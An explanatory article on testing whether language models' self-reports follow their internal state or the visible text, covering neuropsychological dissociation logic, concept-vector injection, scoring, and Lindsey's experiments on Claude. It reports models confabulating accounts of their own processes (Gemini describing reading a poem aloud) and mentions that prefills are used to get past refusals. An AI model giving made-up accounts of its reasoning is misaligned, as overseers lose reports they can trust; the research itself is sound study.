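# Testing whether a language model's self-reports follow its internal state or the text in front of it

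## What these tests ask, and the tools they use

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, answer questions about themselves as readily as questions about anything else. Suppose a user shows a model a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and asks which word comes to mind. The model answers "bread". The user asks where that came from, and the model writes, "I was thinking about bread." A self-report is a reply like this one, in which a model describes its own state, intention or authorship when someone asks.

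Two different processes could produce that sentence. In the first, something in the model's computation represented bread while the model processed the line about the painting, and the reply depends on it. The internal state is this feature of the computation, which the reply is supposed to describe. In the second, the reply depends only on the transcript. The word "bread" already appears in the model's turn, and people who have to explain an odd word they just said usually claim that they had it in mind. A program that is good at continuing text could therefore write the same sentence even if nothing inside it had represented bread beforehand. A surface cue is anything in the visible text that makes such a guess possible.

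Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers from the company that makes Claude, points out that training data include many examples of people introspecting, so a model can act introspective without being so. The bread example simplifies an experiment from the research behind that summary. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) wrote the word into the model's answer himself. The model typically called the word an accident, but said it was intended when he had also altered the model's earlier computation.

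A dissociation test changes either the model's internal state or the text, keeps the other fixed, and checks whether the self-report changes. A report can depend on both, so one comparison is rarely conclusive.

### Single and double dissociation

The reasoning comes from neuropsychology, which studies how brain damage changes what people can do. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts the case of H.M., who could no longer form new conscious memories after surgery on his temporal lobes. He could still learn motor skills, such as drawing objects while looking at their reflection in a mirror. Patients like him can learn a skill but can't remember learning it.

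A single dissociation between conscious recall and mirror drawing could mean that the brain has two separate memory systems, but it could also arise from one. Perhaps both tasks draw on the same capacity and recall needs more of it, in which case moderate damage would ruin recall and leave mirror drawing intact.

In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" for a pattern that closes this gap, in which one manipulation affects measure A but not B, and another affects B but not A. In the textbook case, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses as its prototype, patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, and patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. Two patients in *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* show the pattern. One named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated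 only 60% of spoken words, while the other named 28% of the pictures and repeated every word. These two patients were exceptions, because naming and repetition had a correlation of 0.73 across the whole group of 30.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives Schmidt and Biafora's short proof of why the second patient matters. Suppose a single capacity $p$ drives both scores, so that naming is $f(p)$ and repetition is $g(p)$, and neither score falls when $p$ rises. The first patient names better than the second and so must have more of $p$, but the second repeats better than the first and so must have more of $p$ than the first, which is a contradiction. Any theory in which one process moves both scores in the same direction is therefore false.

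The proof shows that at least two quantities are at work. It doesn't show that each has its own mechanism, though people sometimes read it that way. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which double dissociations emerge from distributed systems with no separable components, including connectionist networks. Language models are also connectionist networks, so a double dissociation in one could show that its self-reports depend on something besides its reading of the text, and still leave open whether it has anything like a dedicated circuit for introspection.

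### Why human self-reports needed such tests

Psychologists learned to distrust plausible self-reports by studying cases where they knew the real cause of the behaviour. The most vivid cases involve split-brain patients, whose corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, was cut to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech, while the right half receives whatever appears on the left side of the visual field.

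*Creative brains* describes an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga in which a patient's right hemisphere saw a picture of a winter scene and his left hemisphere saw a picture of a chicken claw. Asked to choose related pictures, he pointed to a shovel with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, and to a chicken with his right. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, and when the experimenter asked about the shovel, he answered that you need it to clean the chicken coop. LeDoux and colleagues describe another case, in which experimenters flashed the words "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood, and when he explained why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

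Both answers sound plausible, and anyone who had only the conversation would have believed them. The experimenters knew they were wrong only because they had put the cause there themselves. Later work suggests that the two halves of the brain are less isolated than the classic account held. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in the visual field and say so aloud, though detecting that something appeared is much less than knowing that it was a snow scene.

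Blindsight is the opposite failure, in which a state guides a person's behaviour while the person denies having it. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves a person apparently blind in part of the visual field, yet some patients guess well above chance about what is there. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes Lawrence Weiskrantz's patient DB, who could reach for lights with his finger and tell an X from an O. Weiskrantz also introduced what he called commentary keys. After each forced guess, the patient pressed a key to indicate whether he had consciously seen the stimulus or was responding on some other basis, so each trial measured performance and report separately.

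Researchers dispute how completely visual ability is separated from awareness in blindsight. *Seeing without Seeing?* raises the possibility that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision, and notes that most earlier studies offered patients only a yes-or-no answer. The patient DB described "feelings" when stimuli appeared in his blind field. A coarse response scale can make a weak report look like no report, and asking a language model yes-or-no questions about its state carries the same risk. A state can also be present without being reported. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that the yes-or-no reports of eight downloadable models were at chance about changes that a simple classifier could recover from the internals of two of them.

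People without brain damage also misreport the reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but no one mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

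The more useful experiment here is one that Nisbett ran with Bellows. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five details in the file and its instructions, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had swayed each rating. A separate group of observers read only one-line descriptions of the details instead of the file, and judged what effect each would have.

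The two groups' answers were nearly the same, with correlations between .77 and .99 depending on the quality. For ratings of intelligence, participants' accounts of their own reasoning correlated .94 with the true effects, and the observers' answers correlated .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' accounts were very inaccurate (−.31, .14 and .11), and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories about what influences people. They proposed a stricter standard, under which a verbal report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than that of an observer given a general description of the situation.

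Critics argued that several of these studies used unsuitable statistics, and that a reanalysis of the job-applicant data shows that people have some access to their mental processes. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon, who in 1984 defended verbal reports as a rich source of data. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that some people may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. Despite these objections, the observer standard can be a good test, even if people pass it more often than its inventors believed. It applies directly to language models, because the observer can have exactly the same text as the model.

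Researchers can directly change a representation inside a language model and then ask the model about it. Ferrara notes that experimenters cannot set a particular representation in a person's brain this way and have to work through the senses instead.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. The numbers the model computes at each layer and token position are its activations.

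Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. If $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $t$ on entering layer $l$, then

$$h_t^{(l+1)} = h_t^{(l)} + u^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_t^{(l)}\big),$$

where $u^{(l)}$ is whatever that layer contributes. The contribution at position $t$ can draw on positions 1 to $t$ and never on later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

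Information moves between positions through attention. At every layer, each position produces a key, which governs how strongly later positions attend to it, and a value, which is what they receive when they do. The model stores these keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. When a user asks about something from three sentences ago, whatever the model can still use from its processing of those sentences reaches the answer through these keys and values. They carry information about which tokens were there, and they can also carry what the model computed from those tokens, including its prediction of what would come next.

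The residual stream is built up by addition, so a researcher can add to it too. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to the prompt "Tell me about bread", did the same with similar prompts for other words, and subtracted the average for the other words from the activations for bread. The result is a concept vector, a direction in activation space that represents the concept. Concept injection means adding this vector to the residual stream while the model reads unrelated text. This shifts the model's activations towards bread without changing any token it reads. Lindsey warns that the vector may also carry meanings for the model other than the intended one.

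The remaining tool changes the text. A chat transcript alternates between user and model turns, and some interfaces let a person write part or all of the model's turn. Text added this way is called a prefill. People often use prefills to get past a model's refusals by starting its answer for it. Prefilled words enter the network as tokens, just like the rest of the text.

### Why conversation alone cannot settle it

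Once training ends, a model's parameters stay fixed. The activations at a given position then follow from the tokens up to that position:

$$a_t = F(x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

In an unmodified transformer, the same tokens produce the same activations, apart from rounding differences in the hardware, so the internal state changes only when the text does. Randomness enters only when the software picks the next token, which immediately becomes part of the text.

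Suppose a researcher collects a thousand conversations and finds that the model says it was thinking about bread exactly when its activations represent bread. This would not show that the model introspects, because whatever text led the activations to represent bread could also have led, by a separate path, to a reply that mentions bread. A larger sample would not help, since every difference in state comes with a difference in text that might explain the reply. Lindsey opens his paper by noting that genuine introspection looks the same as confabulation in conversation.

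A second copy of the same model, given the transcript, computes the same activations and the same probabilities for every possible answer, so the first copy has no advantage in describing its internal state. Similarly, if a model has a one in ten thousand chance of picking "bread" and happens to pick it, the activations that follow are the same as if a person had prefilled the word. A prefilled word normally differs only in how improbable it was given the earlier text, and the text determines that improbability too.

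Everything a language model computes comes from the text, so "reading its own state" needs explaining. Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge whether it meant to say a word. It could ignore its earlier prediction and work out again, from the raw tokens, what it would have said, or it could use the prediction it had already computed at the earlier position. There is a spectrum between the two. Both start from the text, but they differ in which intermediate quantity the answer depends on. Testing this causal difference means finding out what the model would answer if the earlier prediction had been different and the words the same, which never happens in ordinary use.

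Researchers can separate the effect of internal state from that of the text by intervening on the model's activations. If they add a concept vector and keep the transcript the same token for token, the visible input cannot explain a change in the self-report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this method to rule out external text as the cause. The intervention also gives the model something to report that an unmodified copy with the same transcript lacks. Changing the text while keeping the relevant internal state fixed provides the other half of a double dissociation.

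The method has two limitations. First, the model did not encounter injected vectors in training, so Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions. Second, the method rules out cues in the text only until the model starts to write. An injected vector can change the model's words, which then become part of the transcript and give the model a new cue to read.

### What a self-report must do to count as introspective

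Researchers disagree about how much to demand of a self-report. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan ask only that it accurately describe an internal state and be causally linked to that state. They side with philosophers who play down privileged access, a way of knowing one's own state that is not open to an observer. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues object that this leaves out what matters in practice. A model that inferred its state by rereading its own transcript would qualify, although any outsider could do the same. They require a process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same or less computation and no special knowledge of the situation. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's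 observer standard, with a limit on computation added. *Latent Introspection* (2026) combines the two demands, requiring that a report be causally connected to the state and that third parties be unable to produce it without special access.

Lindsey prefers Song and colleagues' definition to the looser one, but works with four criteria of his own for what he calls introspective awareness.

The first is accuracy, meaning that the description must be true. Models often fail this, for example when they claim knowledge they do not have or misdescribe how they did a calculation.

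The second criterion, grounding, requires that a description depend causally on what it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Even a true description can fail this criterion. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model, but would say this whether or not it had inspected anything, because it learned to say it in training. Concept injection tests grounding directly by changing the state and checking whether the description changes accordingly.

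The third criterion, internality, rules out reports that the model bases on reading its own output. Suppose a researcher injects a concept so strongly that the model cannot stop writing about it, and after a few sentences the model remarks that it seems to have an obsession. The remark is accurate, and it is grounded because the injection caused the obsession. But the model could have inferred the obsession from the text it had already written. Lindsey therefore counts a detection only if the model reports it before mentioning the injected concept.

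Lindsey's fourth criterion requires a metacognitive representation, an internal representation of the state as a state (something like "a thought about love"), which must exist before or during the report and give rise to it. He uses a thought experiment to show what this excludes. Someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as anyone might given the question, and the stimulation then leads it to say "love". The sentence is accurate, depends on the state, and doesn't rely on earlier output, but the model registered nothing about its own state before it said "love".

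He does not claim to demonstrate the fourth criterion directly, and lists this as an important limitation. His indirect evidence depends on how he words the question. If he asks whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts, an urge to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". Provided that the model says "no" when nothing has been injected, some further step has to turn the presence of the concept into a judgement about it. Even then, the model may register only that something is unusual for the context. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, report that models can detect an anomaly without being able to name its content reliably.

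## Choosing conditions that separate state from text

To learn whether a self-report follows the internal state or the text, a researcher has to vary the two independently. The simplest way is to cross them, altering the state or leaving it alone and including a surface cue in the transcript or leaving it out, which makes four conditions.

Lederman and Mahowald ran a similar experiment. They told a model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network on half of all trials, prefilled a short acknowledgement in the model's turn, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The acknowledgement was normally "Ok." To add a cue, they replaced it with the name of a concept, such as "Bread." Someone reading that transcript would see the model produce the word "Bread" right after being told about injected thoughts, and might guess that a researcher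 had injected one. That guess would sometimes be wrong, because the researchers prefilled the word both with and without an injection.

The researcher should ask about a state that the text can suggest but not produce. Reading the word "bread" changes a model's activations, so "yes" might be a true answer to "Are you thinking about bread?" whenever the word is in the transcript. Asking about an injected thought avoids this problem, because a prefilled word doesn't make "yes" true.

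### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows how often the model should say "yes" if its report follows the state, if it follows the text, and if both contribute.

| Condition | Follows the state | Follows the text | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| State unaltered, no cue | rarely | rarely | rarely |
| State unaltered, cue | rarely | often | sometimes |
| State altered, no cue | often | rarely | sometimes |
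| State altered, cue | often | often | most often |

Both hypotheses predict the same answers in the top and bottom rows. If a researcher compares an untouched model reading a bland transcript with an injected model whose transcript mentions the concept, "yes" will be more common in the injected model whichever hypothesis is true. The predictions differ only in the middle rows, where the concept is injected or mentioned but not both, and ordinary conversation rarely produces those conditions.

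"Both contribute" can also produce patterns other than the one in the table. If either the state or the cue is enough by itself, the last three rows will all be high. If the model says "yes" only when an odd state and an odd word occur together, the middle rows will be as low as the top one. In that second case, a researcher who injected concepts only into neutral transcripts would wrongly conclude that the state made no difference.

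### Scoring the answers

The hit rate, $H$, is the share of trials with an altered state on which the model reports the alteration. The false positive rate, $F$, is the share of trials with an unaltered state on which it reports one anyway. Balanced accuracy averages the model's success on the two kinds of trial:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H - F}{2}.$$

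Plain accuracy can be misleading when a test has unequal numbers of injected and control trials. With 90 injected trials and 10 controls, a model that always says "yes" is right 90% of the time. But its hit rate and false positive rate are both 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing at random.

Here is a set of invented results, with 100 trials in each condition.

| "Yes" answers per 100 trials (invented) | No cue | Cue |
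|---|---|---|
| State unaltered | 4 | 22 |
| State altered | 34 | 64 |

Altering the state adds 30 percentage points without the cue (34 − 4) and 42 with it (64 − 22). The effect of state is the average of these, 36 points. The cue adds 18 points when the state is unaltered and 30 when it is altered, so the effect of text is 24 points. The interaction is the amount by which the cue changes the effect of state, 42 − 30 = 12 points. If $r_{sc}$ is the "yes" rate, with $s$ equal to 1 when the state is altered and $c$ equal to 1 when the cue is present, then

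$$\text{state} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{10} - r_{00}) + (r_{11} - r_{01})\big],$$

$$\text{text} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{01} - r_{00}) + (r_{11} - r_{10})\big],$$

$$\text{interaction} = r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00}.$$

In this example both state and text contribute. A real analysis would also put a confidence interval around each estimate.

Pooling the two columns gives a hit rate of 49%, a false positive rate of 13% and a balanced accuracy of 68%. Running only the top-left and bottom-right conditions would have given a hit rate of 64%, a false positive rate of 4% and a balanced accuracy of 80%. The 60-point difference between those two conditions is the effect of state (36 points) plus the effect of text (24 points). Adding the first two formulas shows that the difference always equals the sum of the two effects, so collecting more trials in the same two conditions would never separate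 them.

The interaction is harder to interpret than the two main effects because its direction can depend on the scale. Statisticians often analyse yes-or-no answers as log-odds, $\ln(r/(1-r))$, instead of percentages. In log-odds, the effect of state in the same invented results is about 2.5 without the cue and 1.8 with it, so the cue weakens an effect that it strengthens in percentages. A researcher who cares about the interaction should therefore choose the scale before seeing the data.

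### Comparing the model with an observer

Another way to measure how much the text reveals is to show the transcript to an observer and ask it the same question about the model. The observer can be a copy of the model without the injection, or a different model. Subtracting the observer's accuracy from the self-report's shows how much the self-report adds.

In the invented example, the transcripts for altered and unaltered states are identical. An unaltered copy would therefore be expected to say "yes" equally often to both, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The model scored 68%, 18 points higher. Running the copy here would mainly catch mistakes, such as a cue that appeared more often on injected trials.

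The comparison is more useful when the model has written something before it answers. Suppose an injection of "bread" leads the model to write two sentences about baking first. A copy that reads those sentences can do better than chance. If the model scored 75% and the copy 70% (again invented), only 5 points would need an explanation beyond the text. The copy has to see everything the model wrote before its answer, or the comparison will overstate the model's advantage.

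When nobody has intervened on the original model, a copy will always score the same, so researchers need a different model as the observer. A gap between the two could then reflect a general difference in how well they read transcripts. To control for this, Song and colleagues had four models judge both their own outputs and each other's in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They found that the models had no advantage in judging their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. Binder and colleagues, whose work Lederman and Mahowald summarise, trained the observer on records of the first model's behaviour, but the first model still predicted its own behaviour more accurately.

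A researcher can also design the task so that the text gives an observer no useful clues. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether models can control their internal representations, which is harder than reporting them. In each session, a model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns. It received a score after each turn and tried to raise it without knowing what it measured. The score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature such as positive sentiment from the model's activations. An observer would see only the same sentence and a column of numbers. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model could succeed by writing an obviously kind sentence, because the examples in the prompt revealed what the researchers wanted.

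In the sentiment sessions at the middle layer, the probe's reading and the models' own answers about whether the sentence was positive both became more positive over the turns. This happened whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment, or was random. Without the negative and random conditions, the researchers could have mistaken a general drift for control. Across four models and three datasets, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. The text wasn't perfectly constant, since the models produced the required sentence 93.7% of the time.

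### How the definition of introspection changes the test

Which of these conditions researchers need depends on how they define introspection. Even Comsa and Shanahan's loose definition, which requires only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes, excludes some reports. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, they asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini described brainstorming, picturing elephants on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have read anything aloud before replying, and Comsa and Shanahan concluded that the account most likely imitated human ones in its training data. However, they accept a report whose causal link runs through the model's own output, such as a model's guess at its temperature from the style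 of a sentence it has just written.

Song and colleagues object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person reads it and correctly says they have a fever. The report is accurate and their temperature caused it, but nobody would call it introspection. Song and colleagues want introspection to remove the need for external evaluators, and a report like this doesn't do that.

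A test meant to separate state from text needs a stricter definition of introspection than the loose one, which doesn't require privileged access, because a model that reads its own sentences is following text. The loose definition is still reasonably motivated. Comsa and Shanahan point to accounts on which people understand their own minds much as they understand other people's, by applying a theory of mind to their own behaviour. If those accounts are right, requiring privileged access might rule out much of what people call introspection in humans.

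To meet Comsa and Shanahan's definition, a researcher could compare altered with unaltered states, check that the reports are accurate, and let the model write as much as it likes beforehand. The cue conditions would help check how robust the result is, but the definition doesn't require them. Song and colleagues' definition also requires an observer and a limit on the observer's computation. Beating one weak observer isn't enough, because their definition covers every process a third party could run within that limit.

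It is also unclear what the third party may look at. Song and colleagues would count a report as introspective if a third party could match it only with a computationally intensive probe of the model's internals. But many probes take little computation to run. Applying an existing simple classifier for "bread" to the activations takes far less computation than generating a sentence. On a literal reading, the model's report could then fail even if no reader of the transcript could match it. Whether it fails depends largely on whether the computation used to train the classifier counts.

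Aoki and colleagues define strict privileged access differently. The model must be able to access the quantity because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the model's input and output must be unable to recover it reliably. Whether a probe could recover it doesn't matter. It isn't enough for the observer to be less accurate than the model. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and an observer using the same amount of computation is right 75% of the time. If no other method does better than 75% with that much computation, the model could pass Song and colleagues' test, but it would fail this one if 75% counts as reliable. To meet Aoki and colleagues' standard, a researcher has to keep any informative differences out of the text.

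### What a dissociation shows about mechanisms

Showing that a report depends on the injected state doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for reading that state. Neuropsychologists have argued about this kind of inference for decades.

A single dissociation can occur even when both tasks use the same capacity, if one task needs more of it, as with recall and mirror drawing. Tim Shallice called this a resource artefact in his 1988 book on neuropsychology. Similarly, a weak injection might help a model choose the right concept from a list but never lead it to say that it detected anything. Both answers could depend on the same signal, but the detection question could need more of it.

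Even an apparent double dissociation can arise this way. Suppose a weak injection gives 5% detection and 30% correct choices from the list, while a strong one gives 90% and 60% (invented numbers). Identification is better than detection under the weak injection and worse under the strong one. But both rates rise with injection strength, so a single signal could explain both results if the two measures respond to it along different curves. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) sets out Shallice's solution, which is to compare each measure across patients instead of comparing two measures within one patient. The earlier proof about naming and repetition uses the same method. For a language model, the equivalent is to compare each measure across conditions.

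Like the proof, this solution assumes that more of the underlying resource never makes either score worse. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can produce double dissociations as well as single ones. For example, increasing one signal could raise one measure and lower another. They propose looking for a reversed association, a relationship between two measures that is neither consistently increasing nor consistently decreasing. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, gives a case with three levels of one factor, where both measures rise from the first level to the second, and then one rises while the other falls. No single process can produce this pattern if each measure always moves in one direction as the output of the process increases.

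Henson also shows that one measure is never enough to tell how many processes there are. Two factors can have additive effects on the measure, interact, or even cross over, and a single suitably nonlinear process could still explain the results. The invented table of "yes" answers therefore can't settle the number, however large its effects.

Adding a second measure to the four conditions solves this problem. Suppose the researcher also asks the model to repeat its previous message and counts how often it answers "Bread". Ideally, injection would affect only the reports of injected thoughts, and the prefill would affect only the repetition. Both measures would then be higher with injection and prefill together than with neither. But with injection alone, reports would be higher and repetition lower than with prefill alone. A single signal driving both measures would have to move them in the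 same direction to explain the first difference and in opposite directions to explain the second, so it can't explain both. The researcher only needs to show these differences between conditions, not that either manipulation has exactly zero effect on the other measure, which would be difficult to prove. In a related experiment by Lindsey, models could copy out a sentence while also naming a concept he had injected over the same tokens.

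Using several injection strengths and several cues reduces the risk that one measure is stuck near 0% or 100%. It also lets the researcher plot the two measures against each other, with one point for each condition. If a single signal drives both measures, the points should lie along one rising or falling curve, apart from noise.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection and identification are separable. Part of their evidence is that prefilling the concept word improved identification more than detection. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, the model named the concept much less often at many layers, but detection changed little. These results fit their view, but identification changed more in both cases, so it could simply be the more sensitive measure.

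Their comparison of layers is more informative. In Qwen, one of their two models, detection and identification were both lowest with injection at layer 80. Both were higher at layer 70, where identification peaked. From layer 70 to layer 30, detection rose to its peak while identification fell. This reversal in how the two rates are associated is only suggestive, because noise can affect where a rate peaks. Fewer of Qwen's replies were also coherent around layer 70, and the rates exclude incoherent replies. In Llama, the other model, both rates peaked at layer 30.

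A convincing reversed association would rule out a single signal, but it would not show that the model has two separate modules. Davies describes a system with two components that both contribute to two tasks, but in different proportions. Partial damage to each can produce a double dissociation, although neither task has a component of its own. He also borrows Shallice's example of two patients who are blind in different parts of the visual field. One can see at 9 degrees from the centre but not at 15, and the other can see at 15 but not at 9. They doubly dissociate, but nobody would say that the brain has separate modules for 9 and 15 degrees. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (1991), Chater and Ganis systematically damaged a simple electrical system and argued that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's modules.

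Davies concludes that double dissociations, like other scientific evidence, can favour one theory over its rivals without proving it. In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. H.M.'s results fitted this theory because his short-term memory was normal despite his amnesia. Elizabeth Warrington then described another patient, K.F., who could repeat only the first of two digits but whose long-term learning was normal. Because K.F.'s results contradicted a prediction of the dominant theory, they shifted support towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

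## Changing the model's state while the text stays the same

Lindsey used concept injection to test nine production versions of Claude, and most later experiments follow his procedure closely. The example at each step is "bread", one of his 50 concept words.

### How concept injection works

The vector for bread is the difference between the model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and its average activations on the same prompt with other words. Lindsey used 100 of these, including "desks", "gondolas" and "patience". Subtracting their average removes what all the prompts share, such as the wording of the request and the fact that a reply comes next:

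$$v_{\text{bread}} = h^{(l)}_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h^{(l)}_{w}.$$

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers. If the bread prompt gives (5, 2, −1) and the prompts for other words average (3, 2, 1), the concept vector is the difference, (2, 0, −2). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) applied the same method to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model whose vectors have 5,376 numbers.

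The researcher then chooses a layer, a strength $\alpha$ and a set of token positions. At each of those positions, the injection replaces the residual stream $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

In the three-number example, a strength of 2 adds (4, 0, −4). Macar and colleagues left their vectors at their original length, so a strength of 1 adds the difference between the bread prompt and the average prompt, and a strength of 4 adds four times that. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread across each model, and injected each vector at the layer where he had recorded it.

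The positions where the vector is injected determine how it can affect the answer. Lindsey injected it from the blank line before the question through the end of the model's reply, so it was still acting while the model generated its answer. *Latent Introspection* injected the vector only during the first turn of a two-turn prompt and stopped before the model began to answer, so any effect on the reply had to come through the KV cache.

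Lederman and Mahowald later reused the question about injected thoughts. Control trials use the same prompt with no vector added, so injected and control trials have identical tokens until the reply begins.

Since sampling is random, one reply per condition would be weak evidence. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim an injected thought, and name the right concept. The claim also had to come before the first mention of the concept, or together with it. The invented replies below show how these rules would apply.

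| Reply after an injection of "bread" (invented) | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Yes, I notice an injected thought. It seems to be about bread." | Success |
| "Yes, I notice an injected thought. It seems to be about the sea." | Failure: detection without identification |
| "Bread. That must be the injected thought." | Failure: the word came before the claim |
| "I don't detect anything. All is quiet, like a loaf cooling on a rack." | Failure: the model denied the injection |
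| "Loaf bread crust bread bread" | Failure: incoherent |

### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Lindsey found no false positives in 100 control trials with the production models.

Ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 33%, and choosing the best of many layers and strengths somewhat inflates the observed rate. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Even so, the gap between injected and control trials is too large to be due to chance.

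An injection of "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question is, so naming the right word is not strong evidence that the model recognized its state. If the injection also made the model more likely to say "yes", the two effects could produce a correct report without any such recognition. Lindsey therefore regards the model's detection of the injection as the part that needs explaining, and he ran separate controls for a bias toward "yes".

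Most trials failed. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually said that it detected nothing. It also missed some concepts at strengths that were enough for it to detect others, so a weak signal doesn't fully explain the failures.

In other trials, the model denied the injection, but the injected concept still appeared in its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." This resembles blindsight. Lindsey counts such replies as clear failures, but allows that some introspective process may have occurred and been masked by another tendency, such as an impulse to refuse.

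Sometimes the model reported the injection only after it had affected the reply. In one case, with "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, the model first denied detecting an injected thought, then described its state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", and then broke off to say that this was odd and that it did detect one. The claim was true, but the model could have inferred it from the strange sentence it had just written.

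High injection strengths caused what Lindsey calls "brain damage". The concept took over the reply, as when injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled. Only a narrow range of strengths is therefore useful, and that range differs between concepts, so testing at a single strength will underestimate what a model can do with some of them.

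Successful replies also contain claims that the experiment can't check, since it supports only the detection and basic identification of the injected concept. Lindsey made one vector by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly linked it to loudness or shouting, but it also described the thought as "overly intense". Lindsey warns that the prompt may have led the model to give such descriptions.

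Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models success did not track general ability closely. Training after the initial text-prediction stage seemed to matter more. Lindsey also tested base models, which lack this later training. They often reported injected thoughts on control trials, and none had a success rate above its false positive rate. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests also had many false positives, though a few of them still had clearly more successes than false positives.

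### Checking that the injection does not act like extra text

Lindsey obtained his vectors from activations on text, so injecting the vector for "bread" may make the model process its input as if the word "bread" were written there. The model would then be reporting something it had, in effect, read, even though the transcript was unchanged.

To test this, he showed models a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and injected an unrelated concept, such as "bread", only over the sentence's tokens. With the same injection in both runs, he asked the models in one run what word they thought about when reading the sentence, and in the other to repeat the sentence. If the injection acted like extra text, it should have corrupted the copy, for example by adding the word "bread" or replacing "painting" with it.

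A copy counted as correct only if it reproduced the whole sentence. For the other question, a grading model chose which of ten words, one of them the injected concept, was most closely related to the answer. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Across 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, every model Lindsey reported got both questions right much more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was the same as in the detection experiment.

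A few sentences in the list contain concept words, including "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" and "Lightning flashed across the night sky", so a model could name those concepts from the text alone. Random pairing would rarely match such a sentence with the concept it names, but anyone reusing the list should exclude those pairs.

An exact copy shows that the injection didn't overwrite the model's record of the sentence, but not that the model classes bread as a thought and the painting as text. An injection two thirds of the way through the network leaves the earlier layers at those positions unchanged, including their stored keys and values. The model could copy the sentence from those layers even if later layers couldn't distinguish the injection from input. Lindsey proposes a similar explanation, in which repeating the line relies on attention in early layers and answering the question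 about thoughts relies on attention in later ones. He doesn't find the result very surprising.

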